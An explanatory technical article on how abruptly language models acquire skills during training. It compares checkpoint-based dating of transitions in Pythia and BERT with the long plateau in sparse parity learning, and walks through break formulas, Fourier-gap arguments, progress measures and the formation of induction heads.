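# Sudden skill acquisition in language model training compared with learning sparse parity

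## What is being compared and how abruptness is measured

A language model learns through a long series of small updates to its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Its average error over a large body of text usually falls smoothly during training, but individual skills can improve suddenly, so a model that fails at a task may do it well a little later. Researchers call such changes breakthroughs, phase changes or emergence. Sparse parity, a small artificial problem, is an extreme case. The error stays flat for most of training and then drops sharply, even though the weights change steadily throughout. How closely real language models match this pattern depends partly on how "sudden" is defined and partly on how often researchers saved copies of the model during training.

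This comparison concerns skills that appear suddenly within a single training run. "Emergence" also commonly refers to skills that large models have and small ones lack, but comparing a large model with a small one doesn't show how quickly either model learned anything.

### Prediction, loss and attention

Most current language models train on next-token prediction. The model receives the start of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow. Masked language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) hid 15 per cent of the tokens in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which follows BERT through training.

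Loss is calculated the same way for both. If a model gives probability p to the actual token, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that splits its probability evenly between two candidates, one of them correct, has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One that spreads it evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. A published loss curve averages this over many tokens, so a model can improve a lot on a rare kind of token while the curve hardly changes.

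A step is one update of the weights, for which the model processes a batch of text. Batch sizes differ between projects, so comparing step counts can be misleading. Chen and colleagues used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens per step. The Pythia models, described below, used sixteen times as many, so they had processed far more text by the same step. Tokens are therefore often a better measure of training progress than steps.

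A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some step. Researchers usually have only checkpoints from which to work out when a model acquired a skill, because they think of most tests after training has ended. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of repeated training runs, changing the seed changes only the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. If two runs that differ only in seed acquire a skill at different times, the model's size and training recipe cannot be the reason.

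Several of the cases involve attention heads. All the models discussed here are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each position in the text and revise it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a score against each position available to it (only the current and earlier ones in a next-token model, all of them in BERT), converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and brings in the weighted average of what those positions carry. The grid of attention weights is the head's attention pattern, which researchers can plot. A previous-token head, for instance, puts most of its attention weight on the token immediately before the current one. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters (also called weights) has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 patterns for any given text.

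### The Pythia checkpoints and their gap

Much of the public evidence comes from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which released next-token models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with their training data and 154 checkpoints per model. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run covers about 300 billion. Van der Wal and colleagues later added runs with nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using the same checkpoint schedule, for a total of ten runs per size.

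The checkpoint schedule is dense by the standards of public models, but it has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, that gap runs from about 1.07 billion to 2.10 billion tokens. Suppose one model's score rises linearly from 0 to 90 over those 488 steps, while another's jumps from 0 to 90 within five of them. The checkpoints would show 0 and then 90 for both models. Both rises would also look like sudden jumps on a chart of the whole run, where 488 steps take up a third of one per cent of the width.

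The later intervals between checkpoints are about twice as wide in steps, so this gap is not unusual for the schedule. It matters because several of the changes in the following sections happen within it, and the checkpoints cannot show how fast they occurred. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), which tracks several quantities through this part of training, notes that the public checkpoints can place changes in the interval but cannot show their order.

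Other public model families may not help. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, probably too late for the change that paper studies. The reliable solution is to retrain a model and save checkpoints more often. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public checkpoints too coarse and retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Retraining takes little compute for a model of this size but a great deal for a large one, so fine-grained evidence comes mostly from small models.

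When a model can't be retrained, the date given for a skill's appearance should be reported with its uncertainty. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, find the first checkpoint at which the model ranks the correct token first, and date the skill to the midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one. If those checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, the skill is dated to step 756, give or take up to 244 steps.

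### A formula for the break

Chen and colleagues give an explicit definition of where a curve breaks. For a measure f, a step t and a window Δ,

$$\operatorname{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. The break is the step where the difference is largest, which is where the curve bends upward most sharply. Where no checkpoint exists at the required distance, a value is filled in from the available checkpoints.

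An invented series shows how this behaves. Let a score on some test, in per cent, run as follows:

| Step (thousands) | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 34 | 46 | 58 | 70 |

With Δ = 1,000 steps, the break is at step 4,000, where the formula gives (12 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 12. The next-highest value is 6, at step 7,000. With Δ = 3,000, the break moves to step 8,000, where the value is (58 − 24) − (24 − 12) = 22, compared with 16 at step 4,000. Widening the window therefore moves the break from the small, sharp jump to the long climb. Both are real features of the curve, so a reported break is not fully defined without its Δ.

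The choice of time axis also matters. Training curves are often plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the step count takes up equal width. It is then natural to compare the score at a given step with the scores at half and double that step count. In the same series, this puts the sharpest bend at step 6,000, with (70 − 14) − (14 − 0) = 42. A score that rises by the same amount every thousand steps is a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it appears to stay low for a long time and then rise steeply.

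Plotting against steps can also make steady learning look abrupt if the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) moves the weights much further per step during some stretch of training. Chen and colleagues therefore redrew their curves against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, and the approximate length of the path the weights had travelled.

The choice of measure can shift the date of the break most of all. With Δ = 1,000, cubing the invented score moves the break from step 4,000 to step 11,000, though the model is unchanged. Cubing is roughly what happens when a test counts an answer only if three tokens are all correct. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a real case, in which models learned tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the right answer reached its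 midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50 per cent. At that earlier point accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent, so the models could not yet do the tasks in any useful sense. The paper therefore dates skills by accuracy, which is defensible, but log-probability is the better measure for finding early signs of learning.

The formula picks out the sharpest upward bend in a curve, so on a falling loss it marks the end of the drop. With losses of 4, 4, 2 and 2 at four successive checkpoints, its value is −2 at the second, where the fall begins, and +2 at the third, where it stops. Flipping the sign makes it mark the start instead. The formula also returns an answer for a noisy curve with no transition, because such a curve still has a sharpest bend somewhere. It can therefore date a transition but cannot establish that one occurred.

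### Four questions for each case

For that, the size of the change has to come in, along with what was happening inside the model. The same four questions apply to every case:

1. Was the visible measure flat beforehand?
2. What share of the final gain falls within the transition?
3. Did some internal quantity move first?
4. Did anyone show that this quantity causes the skill, or predicts when it will arrive?

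Measuring a rise's share of the total gain guards against mistaking a sharp but small rise for a transition. In the invented series, the jump after step 4,000 accounts for 12 of the 70 points, about 17 per cent. The climb from step 8,000 to step 12,000 takes four times as long but accounts for 66 per cent. If a transition is a short stretch with most of the gain, only the climb could qualify, and whether it is short depends on whether the whole run lasts 16,000 steps or 143,000. An outlier can also distort the denominator. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent author, at one stage dated a skill to the point where it reached half of the run's own maximum. Howe switched to fixed thresholds after a single outlier late in one run spoiled the dates.

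A model can make progress while its curve is flat. At step 7,000, the cubed version of the invented score is still below half a per cent, but the plain score has already reached 16 per cent, so a better test is enough to reveal the learning. In other cases, as with parity, every measure of the model's output may be flat while its internals move towards the solution. Only a progress measure, a quantity computed from the weights or the attention patterns, will then show the learning. It's also possible that nothing relevant is happening, but failing to find a progress measure doesn't establish this, because a better one may exist.

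Finding an internal quantity that rose before the skill did is weak evidence by itself, however. A model has a huge number of internal quantities, many of them drift throughout training, and it is easy to pick one that fits after the run is finished. The fourth question is therefore whether the internal change caused the skill. A common causal test is to disable an attention head in the finished model and see whether the skill disappears. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out, this shows only that the finished model needs the head, not that the head's formation brought about the skill. Attention patching is a closer test. Baherwani and colleagues take the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a skill appears, impose them on the checkpoint just before, leave the rest of the earlier model unchanged, and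 measure how much of the skill results. An even more direct test is to encourage or block the internal structure during training and see whether the skill's appearance shifts with it.

Howe's standard for showing that an internal signal predicts a skill is stricter than most. Across runs that differ only in their seed, the signal should appear earlier in the runs that learn the skill earlier, which Howe measures with a rank correlation. A signal that appears at the same moment as the skill would rank the runs perfectly but give no warning, so Howe also reports the lead time, which is the number of steps between signal and skill, and the rate of false alarms in runs built so that the skill can never form. A test like this needs many runs of the same model. Pythia has ten runs at each size up to 410 million parameters. For the larger sizes, Biderman and colleagues released one run on the full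 data and one on a version with near-duplicates removed.

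## Sparse parity: a flat loss curve with steady change in the weights

Sparse parity is one of the few problems where researchers can make substantial progress on all four questions. It takes so little compute that they can run it a million times, and one version has an analytical solution. Each example is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, so it is −1 if an odd number of those k bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The same k bits determine the label throughout a run, and the learner has to identify them. In (50,3)-parity, for instance, 47 of the 50 bits don't affect the label.

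### Why two bits out of three are worth nothing

Suppose the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a learner has already found the first two.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label if x₃ = +1 | Label if x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In every row the label is +1 half the time, so any rule based on x₁ and x₂ alone gets 50 per cent right, the same as guessing. In most problems, finding some of the relevant bits improves accuracy. If the label were the majority vote of the three bits, for example, a learner that had found only one of them could score 75 per cent.

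A learner's score also doesn't reveal how many of its guessed bits are correct. If it guesses a set of bits and predicts their product, it scores 50 per cent unless the set is exactly right. For (50,3)-parity, 19,599 of the 19,600 possible sets of three score 50 per cent.

Twenty examples nearly always contain enough information to identify the correct set, because each one rules out about half of the wrong sets. A computer can find the correct set by checking every set, or faster by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, if the labels contain no errors. Neural networks ordinarily learn by gradient descent instead. It uses a batch of examples to estimate how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so it works from noisy averages over the data. Theorists call a learner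 restricted to such averages a statistical query learner, and results beginning with Michael Kearns in 1998 show that the computation it needs for sparse parity must grow roughly as n^k.

### Networks learn it anyway, after a long wait

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained about a hundred million small networks on parity problems. Their main grid covered n of 10, 20 and 30, k of 2, 3 and 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. They drew fresh examples at every step, so the networks could not make progress by memorising a training set.

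The grid included fifteen network designs. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to it. In half of these networks that function was ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, and in the other half it raised the sum to the power k. Eight designs used neurons with a zigzag or wave-shaped activation, for which a single neuron is enough to represent parity. The last, called a PolyNet, multiplied k weighted sums together. Barak and colleagues also trained a simplified transformer, which was less reliable and needed batches of at least 16 and a different optimiser. (A later section returns to transformers on this task.)

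All fifteen designs solved every combination of n and k. The standard was fairly lenient, since a design only had to reach perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs, at the best of four learning rates (which set how far the weights move per step). But with large enough batches, training was very reliable. In nearly all the designs, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell quickly.

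The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a small multiple of k, which theorists write as n^O(k). This is close to the best that a statistical query learner can do. For n = 30 and k = 3, n^k is 27,000, while a search through every subset of 30 bits would have more than a billion candidates. This scaling does not hold indefinitely, because at a constant learning rate the exponent increases as n grows.

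### Evidence against lucky guessing

Random guessing would also produce a long flat stretch followed by sudden success. The step counts don't rule this out, because a search through random sets of k bits would also take about n^k guesses. But it would be odd for a network to search only sets of size k when nothing in its design or starting weights favours small sets.

The distribution of finishing times is better evidence. If every guess has the same chance of success, the most likely finishing time is the first guess, and about 7 per cent of runs, or some 67,000 in a million, would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, so the networks couldn't skip whatever they were doing during the plateau.

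They also restarted training from the same initial weights with different random batches. These runs finished at quite similar times, whereas runs with different initial weights finished at very different times. So the initial weights largely determine when the transition comes, and the batches matter much less. The repeated Pythia runs change both the weights and the batches, so those runs alone can't separate the two effects in a language model.

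A third argument concerns width, the number of neurons in a layer. With k = 3 and n of 30, 40 and 50, Barak and colleagues tried widths from one neuron to three million. Convergence times levelled off as width grew, and the main benefit of extra width was fewer very slow runs. If each neuron were guessing independently, a thousand times as many neurons should instead find the answer about a thousand times sooner.

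Later work makes this argument less decisive. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied training on a limited, fixed set of examples, where width does act as a parallel search because a wider network is more likely to contain a "lottery ticket" neuron, whose starting weights let it learn the relevant bits from fewer examples. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that wider networks learn faster even with fresh examples. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) argues that the variety of the neurons' functions matters, rather than the number of neurons. These results are compatible with a levelling-off at extreme widths, but they mean that the effect of width alone can't show whether a network is searching, and that the absence of early successes is stronger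 evidence.

Another possibility is that the networks were imitating Gaussian elimination. Barak and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random, which defeats that method. With enough training steps, networks still learned the parity when 49 per cent of the labels were flipped.

### A small bias in the first gradient

The relevant bits turn out to have an advantage from the first step. The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, so that it outputs the sum of the bits if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Let the loss be minus the label times the output, known as the correlation loss. Raising weight i slightly changes the output by an amount proportional to xᵢ when the sum is positive, and has no effect when it is negative. The average push on the weight is therefore

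$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\big(\textstyle\sum_j x_j>0\big)\Big]$$

where y is the label and the last factor is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is one of them, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels it, because xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. So the push on each weight measures how strongly a majority vote over all n bits correlates with a product of either k − 1 or k + 1 of them. When k is small compared with n, the shorter product correlates more strongly. Barak and colleagues call the difference between these correlations, known as Fourier coefficients, a Fourier gap.

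For the majority vote, with n odd and k even, the push on a relevant weight is exactly (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the push on an irrelevant one. In (51,4)-parity the ratio is about 16, but both pushes are tiny, at roughly 0.00115 and 0.00007. A single example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the average, so the noise is far larger than the signal, and on this account the network spends the plateau averaging the noise away. Shrinking the standard error to the size of the larger push would take about 380,000 examples. With batches of 32, that would be around 12,000 steps if the weights stayed fixed.

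Barak and colleagues' theorem for ordinary two-layer networks is narrower than their experiments. It requires an even k, starting weights of equal size with random signs, and batches of roughly n^k examples. A batch that large reveals the relevant bits in a single step, so learning in this setting involves no long wait. For the more common uniform and Gaussian (bell-curve) starting weights, they computed the gaps by brute force over all strings of 15 bits and found that gaps comparable to the majority vote's were reasonably common. They also found that the gap tended to widen during training in a network with one sine-wave neuron, which their theory doesn't predict.

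*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that with Gaussian starting weights, the relevant correlations are typically exponentially small in k. Unless it trains for exponentially many steps, a two-layer ReLU network trained on the correlation loss, with Gaussian noise added to each step, then changes almost as if it had no gradient. This applies to any fixed parity that is large enough, including the product of all n bits. The experiments used small k, so the result doesn't contradict them. With 100 neurons, 2,000 inputs, 1,000 steps and a noise variance of 1, the theorem takes effect at about 1,500 relevant bits. The Fourier gap therefore explains how networks learn *sparse* parities but can't explain every skill that depends on many parts.

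### Measuring movement during the plateau

If the relevant weights receive a small but consistent push, their movement should be detectable before the loss changes. After t steps, a consistent push has moved a weight by an amount proportional to t, while random noise has moved it by an amount proportional to √t. Ten times as many steps therefore give ten times the drift but only about three times the noise. Barak and colleagues used this to define a progress measure,

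$$\rho_t=\max_i\,\lvert w_{t,i}-w_{0,i}\rvert$$

which is the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value. It has the practical advantage that nobody needs to know the relevant bits to calculate it.

Weights also move when there is nothing to learn, so Barak and colleagues ran a control with random labels. The measure distinguished the two runs during the plateau, before loss or accuracy improved. On real labels, it rose in a way that noise alone could not explain. Plots of the individual weights showed the relevant ones separating steadily from the rest. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

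This is good evidence that something changes before the transition, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting when the transition will happen. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity that carries information about the remaining training time, and they acknowledge that this definition includes trivial measures. For example, the step number would qualify for a program that checks a fixed list of candidates in order. Barak and colleagues describe the work on ρ as preliminary and don't report how accurately it predicts the finishing time across seeds, which is the test that Howe applies. The argument that the weight movement causes the transition is mostly mathematical.

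### Deriving the plateau

The clearest mathematical analysis is of the disjoint-PolyNet, an idealised network that Barak and colleagues designed to make the calculation possible. It divides the n inputs into k equal blocks, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together. Each block contains exactly one relevant bit, which makes the task somewhat easier than ordinary parity. With 300 inputs and k = 3, there are a million possible answers instead of about 4.5 million, but the network still has to find the one relevant bit among 100 in each block.

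Let k = 3, with all weights starting at 1, and train on the correlation loss. To remove the noise, assume infinitely small steps along the exact average gradient, so that t measures continuous training time rather than a number of steps. The average gradient on every irrelevant weight is then zero, and those weights stay at 1. The push on the relevant weight in one block is the product of the relevant weights in the other two. All three start equal and remain equal, so their common value w follows

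$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^2,\qquad w(0)=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w(t)=\frac{1}{1-t}$$

The weight doubles by t = 0.5, reaches 10 at t = 0.9, and goes to infinity at t = 1.

Accuracy depends on whether the relevant weight can outvote the other inputs in its block. With 100 inputs per block, the 99 irrelevant ones add up to a random number with mean zero and standard deviation √99, or about 9.95. Let a be the block's advantage, meaning the probability that its sum has the same sign as its relevant bit minus the probability that it has the opposite sign. If Z is a standard normal variable, then approximately

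$$a=P\big(|Z|\le w/9.95\big),\qquad \text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12a^3$$

Two wrong signs cancel out, so the network gives the right answer whenever an even number of blocks are wrong. For three independent blocks, the advantages therefore multiply, which produces the cube.

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Advantage a | One block matches its own bit | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.080 | 54.0% | 50.03% |
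| 0.5 | 2 | 0.159 | 58.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.385 | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.685 | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.956 | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| 0.97 | 33.3 | 0.999 | 99.96% | 99.9% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled and so has each block's advantage, yet the network's accuracy has risen by less than a fifth of a percentage point. On a test of 8,192 examples, the size Barak and colleagues used, the standard error is about 0.55 points. Telling 50.2 per cent from 50 with reasonable confidence would take about 250,000 examples. (The irrelevant inputs always add up to an odd whole number, so the exact accuracy climbs in small steps around the smooth curve used here.)

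The loss curve is flat because multiplying small numbers gives a much smaller one. An advantage of 0.16 is substantial in one block, but 0.16³ is only about 0.004. A researcher who knew the relevant bits could detect progress earlier by checking one block on its own. It would match 58 per cent of the time at t = 0.5 and 69 per cent at t = 0.8 (second-to-last column of the table), while the full network was still close to chance.

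The product also slows the weights down. Each relevant weight gets a push equal to the product of the others, so all of them grow slowly while they are small and much faster once they are large. This effect is the larger of the two. If w rose linearly from 1 to 33.3, accuracy would pass 51 per cent after about 8 per cent of the climb. In the actual solution, it does so at t = 0.71. The change in the weights is therefore only partly "steady", because it is continuous and in the right direction but also accelerates.

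The correlation loss isn't perfectly flat either. Its average value is −w³, which falls from −1 at the start to −8 at t = 0.5. But its standard deviation across individual examples is about 1,000, so even an average over 8,192 examples has a standard error of about 11. On a plot of the loss, the drop would be indistinguishable from noise.

Barak and colleagues generalise this in their Theorem 6. Write T(ε) for the first time at which the error is at most ε, and n′ for the number of inputs per block. Then for k of at least 3,

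$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)}\ge 1-O\big((n')^{1-k/2}\big)$$

The left side is the share of the time to perfect accuracy that the network spends with more than 49 per cent error. The reasoning extends the example above to general k, where the relevant weight follows dw/dt = w^(k−1). Once the weight reaches b, a fraction b^(2−k) of the total time remains. Accuracy stays near chance until b is comparable to √n′, the typical size of the irrelevant sum, so the remaining fraction is of order (n′)^(1−k/2).

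As blocks get larger, this fraction shrinks towards zero, but slowly for k = 3. With 100 inputs per block, 29 per cent of the training time is still left when accuracy reaches 51 per cent. With 10,000 inputs, about 3 per cent is left. Adding a relevant bit also shrinks the fraction, to only 4 per cent for k = 4 and blocks of 100. The theorem bounds only a share of training time, and it applies to an ideal process without noise. A separate theorem shows that, with real batches of any size and a suitable learning-rate schedule, the network learns within roughly (n′)^(2k−1) steps. Both theorems assume that the product of the relevant weights is positive at the start, which is true only half the time when their signs are random.

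### When there is no plateau

Two of the fifteen designs, the two-layer networks with 100 and 1,000 neurons that raise each sum to the power k, had no plateau. Their error began to fall almost immediately, at first roughly in a straight line. It fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. The ReLU networks kept their sharp transitions at every batch size tried. Barak and colleagues leave the reason open, but the result shows that the plateau depends on the network and how it trains as well as on the task.

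The length of the plateau also depends on the optimiser. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained networks on sparse parity with a fixed set of examples. With ordinary gradient descent, test error stayed on a long plateau before the networks generalised, while a modified version escaped the plateau early. This setup differs slightly from the one above because a network trained repeatedly on the same examples can memorise them. In similar experiments by Barak and colleagues, some networks reached zero error on their training examples long before their test error fell, a pattern known as grokking. In such cases, the training loss is low during the plateau, and only performance on new examples stays flat.

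Training can plateau without being stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an example, the parity of all n bits in a model that combines its inputs in pairs up a tree. It proves that no spurious minima of minimum norm (roughly, with weights no larger than necessary) obstruct learning in this case. A downhill path from the starting point exists, but any such path has order at least n/2, so it begins extremely flat. The PolyNet's loss is similarly flat when its relevant weights are near zero, because it changes there only with their k-th power.

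### What the outputs show during the transition

A disjoint-PolyNet's output never correlates with any single bit, so until the transition its predictions contain almost no usable information about what it has learned. An ordinary network's predictions do contain such information, but only briefly. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 neurons on (100,6)-parity for 20 million steps. The transition began at about 9.7 million steps and ended at about 10.8 million, so the network was on the plateau for roughly 90 per cent of the steps it took to learn the task.

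During the transition, the network's predictions correlated much more strongly with the six relevant bits individually than with the other 94. These correlations don't improve accuracy, because no single bit gives any information about the label. They look like a by-product of a partly learned solution, and they faded as training continued. Measuring accuracy would not reveal them, but correlating the outputs with each bit would show which inputs the network was relying on.

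Panigrahi and colleagues then checked whether another network could use this information. They trained a network of only 100 neurons to imitate the large one. For the first million steps it copied a checkpoint from partway through the large network's training, and after that it copied the final model. The small network reached 100 per cent accuracy when the checkpoint came from the middle of the transition, at 10.2 million steps, but not when it came from the beginning or the end. The useful signal was therefore present for only part of the transition, which lasted 1.1 million steps. For some of their experiments they saved checkpoints every 100,000 steps, which would put about eleven in the transition. Saving one every two million steps could have missed the transition.

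This experiment is closer to a causal test than the weight-movement plots are, because the choice of checkpoint changed whether the small network learned. It shows that the partial solution contains information that speeds up learning in another network, but not which change inside the large network started the transition.

In deeper networks, the layers can also depend on each other. Barak and colleagues built networks of three and four layers in which each neuron squares its input, so one layer can represent a product of at most two bits. When the target is a product of four bits, training the layers one at a time gives the first layer no signal, because its output is useful only in combination with later layers. When all the layers were trained together, a three-layer network learned products of up to four bits, and a four-layer network learned products of up to eight.

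Language differs from parity in that partial knowledge usually helps. A model that knows only the previous word can predict the next one better than chance. Consistent with this, Panigrahi and colleagues found that BERT-style models trained on Wikipedia and books gradually learned features covering longer stretches of context. Some language modelling skills could still require several parts at once, with none of them useful alone. Edelman and colleagues suggest that sparse parity can stand in for real problems in which the answer depends on a few particular inputs. Barak and colleagues left open how far natural tasks, such as processing language and writing programs, contain parity-like subtasks.

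## Induction heads in language model training runs

Copying a phrase from earlier in a text appears to need two attention heads in different layers, and the second head can't find the right token without the first. Language models acquire this skill early in training, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the change is large enough to show in the average loss.

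### How two heads copy a name

Suppose a text opens with "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D", and the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The right continuation is "urs". An attention head's score for an earlier position depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key at the earlier one. Two heads can find "urs" in three steps:

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head attends one position back, reads "D", and adds to the "urs" position a record that "D" came before it.
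2. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer uses "D" as its query. Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the first "urs".
3. The induction head reads "urs" from that position and writes a signal at the current one that raises the logit of "urs", the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

The same two heads then supply "ley" after "urs".

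One layer isn't enough for this, because all heads in a layer read their input before any of them writes its output. The key at "urs" would therefore describe only "urs", not the "D" before it.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in the training data, so researchers can test for it by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on this test. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which the prefix-matching score measures, and it must raise the attended token's logit.

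In a comment published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis described how his group at Redwood Research replicated the finding and tested this account. In two-layer models, they replaced the previous-token head's attention with a perfect previous-token pattern, which recovered 99 per cent of the head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65 per cent. Letting the rule match two preceding tokens instead of one raised this to about 75 per cent.

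### A sudden gain early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs (the layers of neurons that ordinary transformers place between attention layers). A full-scale series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by comparing the average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of 10,000 texts. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gain from the extra context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.15 nats, the ratio is 1.16.

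Several heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss curve, which normally flattens as training continues, also became steeper for a while, the only part of training where it was not convex. The paper calls this a bump, although the loss was falling faster, not rising. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The final gain from the 50th to the 500th token was about the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they build most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The comparison leaves out that early advantage, so it measures only part of what a model gets from context.

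Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the slope of the in-context learning score, so the score's fastest rise there is expected. The window's match with the prefix-matching scores and the bump in the loss is better evidence, because they did not use either to choose it.

Olsson and colleagues could time the changes more precisely in the small models than in the full-scale ones. They saved 200 checkpoints for each small model, one about every 50 million tokens. The change came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in these models, a range that contains about 40 checkpoints. The full-scale models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, with the step count doubling each time. On the basic schedule, checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside that range. (The two largest models processed more tokens per step after the 2.1 billion mark.) With so few checkpoints,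 the speed of the change is uncertain, and Olsson and colleagues call coincidence across 15 points weaker evidence.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the timing of the transition. But in the small models, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the transition. The rising learning rate probably isn't the cause, since one-layer models trained on the same schedule had no transition, but it could affect how abrupt the change looks when plotted against tokens.

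Later work with the Pythia models found the same pattern. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that the models' in-context learning score rose most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, almost exactly where the early checkpoints have a gap. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a new one-billion-parameter model on the Pythia recipe and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens. Many heads' prefix-matching scores still rose suddenly, so the abruptness at this size is not just an effect of missing checkpoints.

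The number of training tokens needed for induction heads to form varies between runs. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike*, one-layer and two-layer GPT-2 models began to diverge at only 32 to 64 million tokens. The next section covers how batch and context size affect the timing.

### Tokens that improve and tokens that get worse

Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens before and after the transition, because the average loss doesn't show which kind of prediction improved. They used the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, in which the name "Dursley" occurs many times. The model became much better at predicting "leys" at the end of "The Dursleys", which it could copy from an earlier occurrence of the name.

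The model also became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" in the passage came before "Dursley", so after the transition the model predicted "D" and gave less probability to the correct token. A model that had learned to copy would make this mistake, whereas a general improvement in language ability wouldn't explain it. Most of the large changes in the passage involved repeated tokens. Predictions improved where the text repeated itself and got worse where it departed from what came before.

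Olsson and colleagues offer this single passage as an illustration. For a broader measure, they recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens from different texts and reduced these losses to the two directions in which the models varied most. During the transition, the path of each multi-layer model along these directions turned sharply, but the one-layer model's path did not.

### Testing whether the heads cause the gain

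If in-context learning improves because induction heads form, making the heads easier to form should bring the improvement forward. The difficult part of the circuit is getting information about the previous token into each key. Olsson and colleagues built this into the architecture with "smeared keys". At position j, each head uses

$$k'_j=\lambda\,k_j+(1-\lambda)\,k_{j-1}$$

where k is the ordinary key and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If λ is close to 0, the position holding "urs" has the key of "D". A head looking for "D" then attends to "urs" without any help from an earlier layer.

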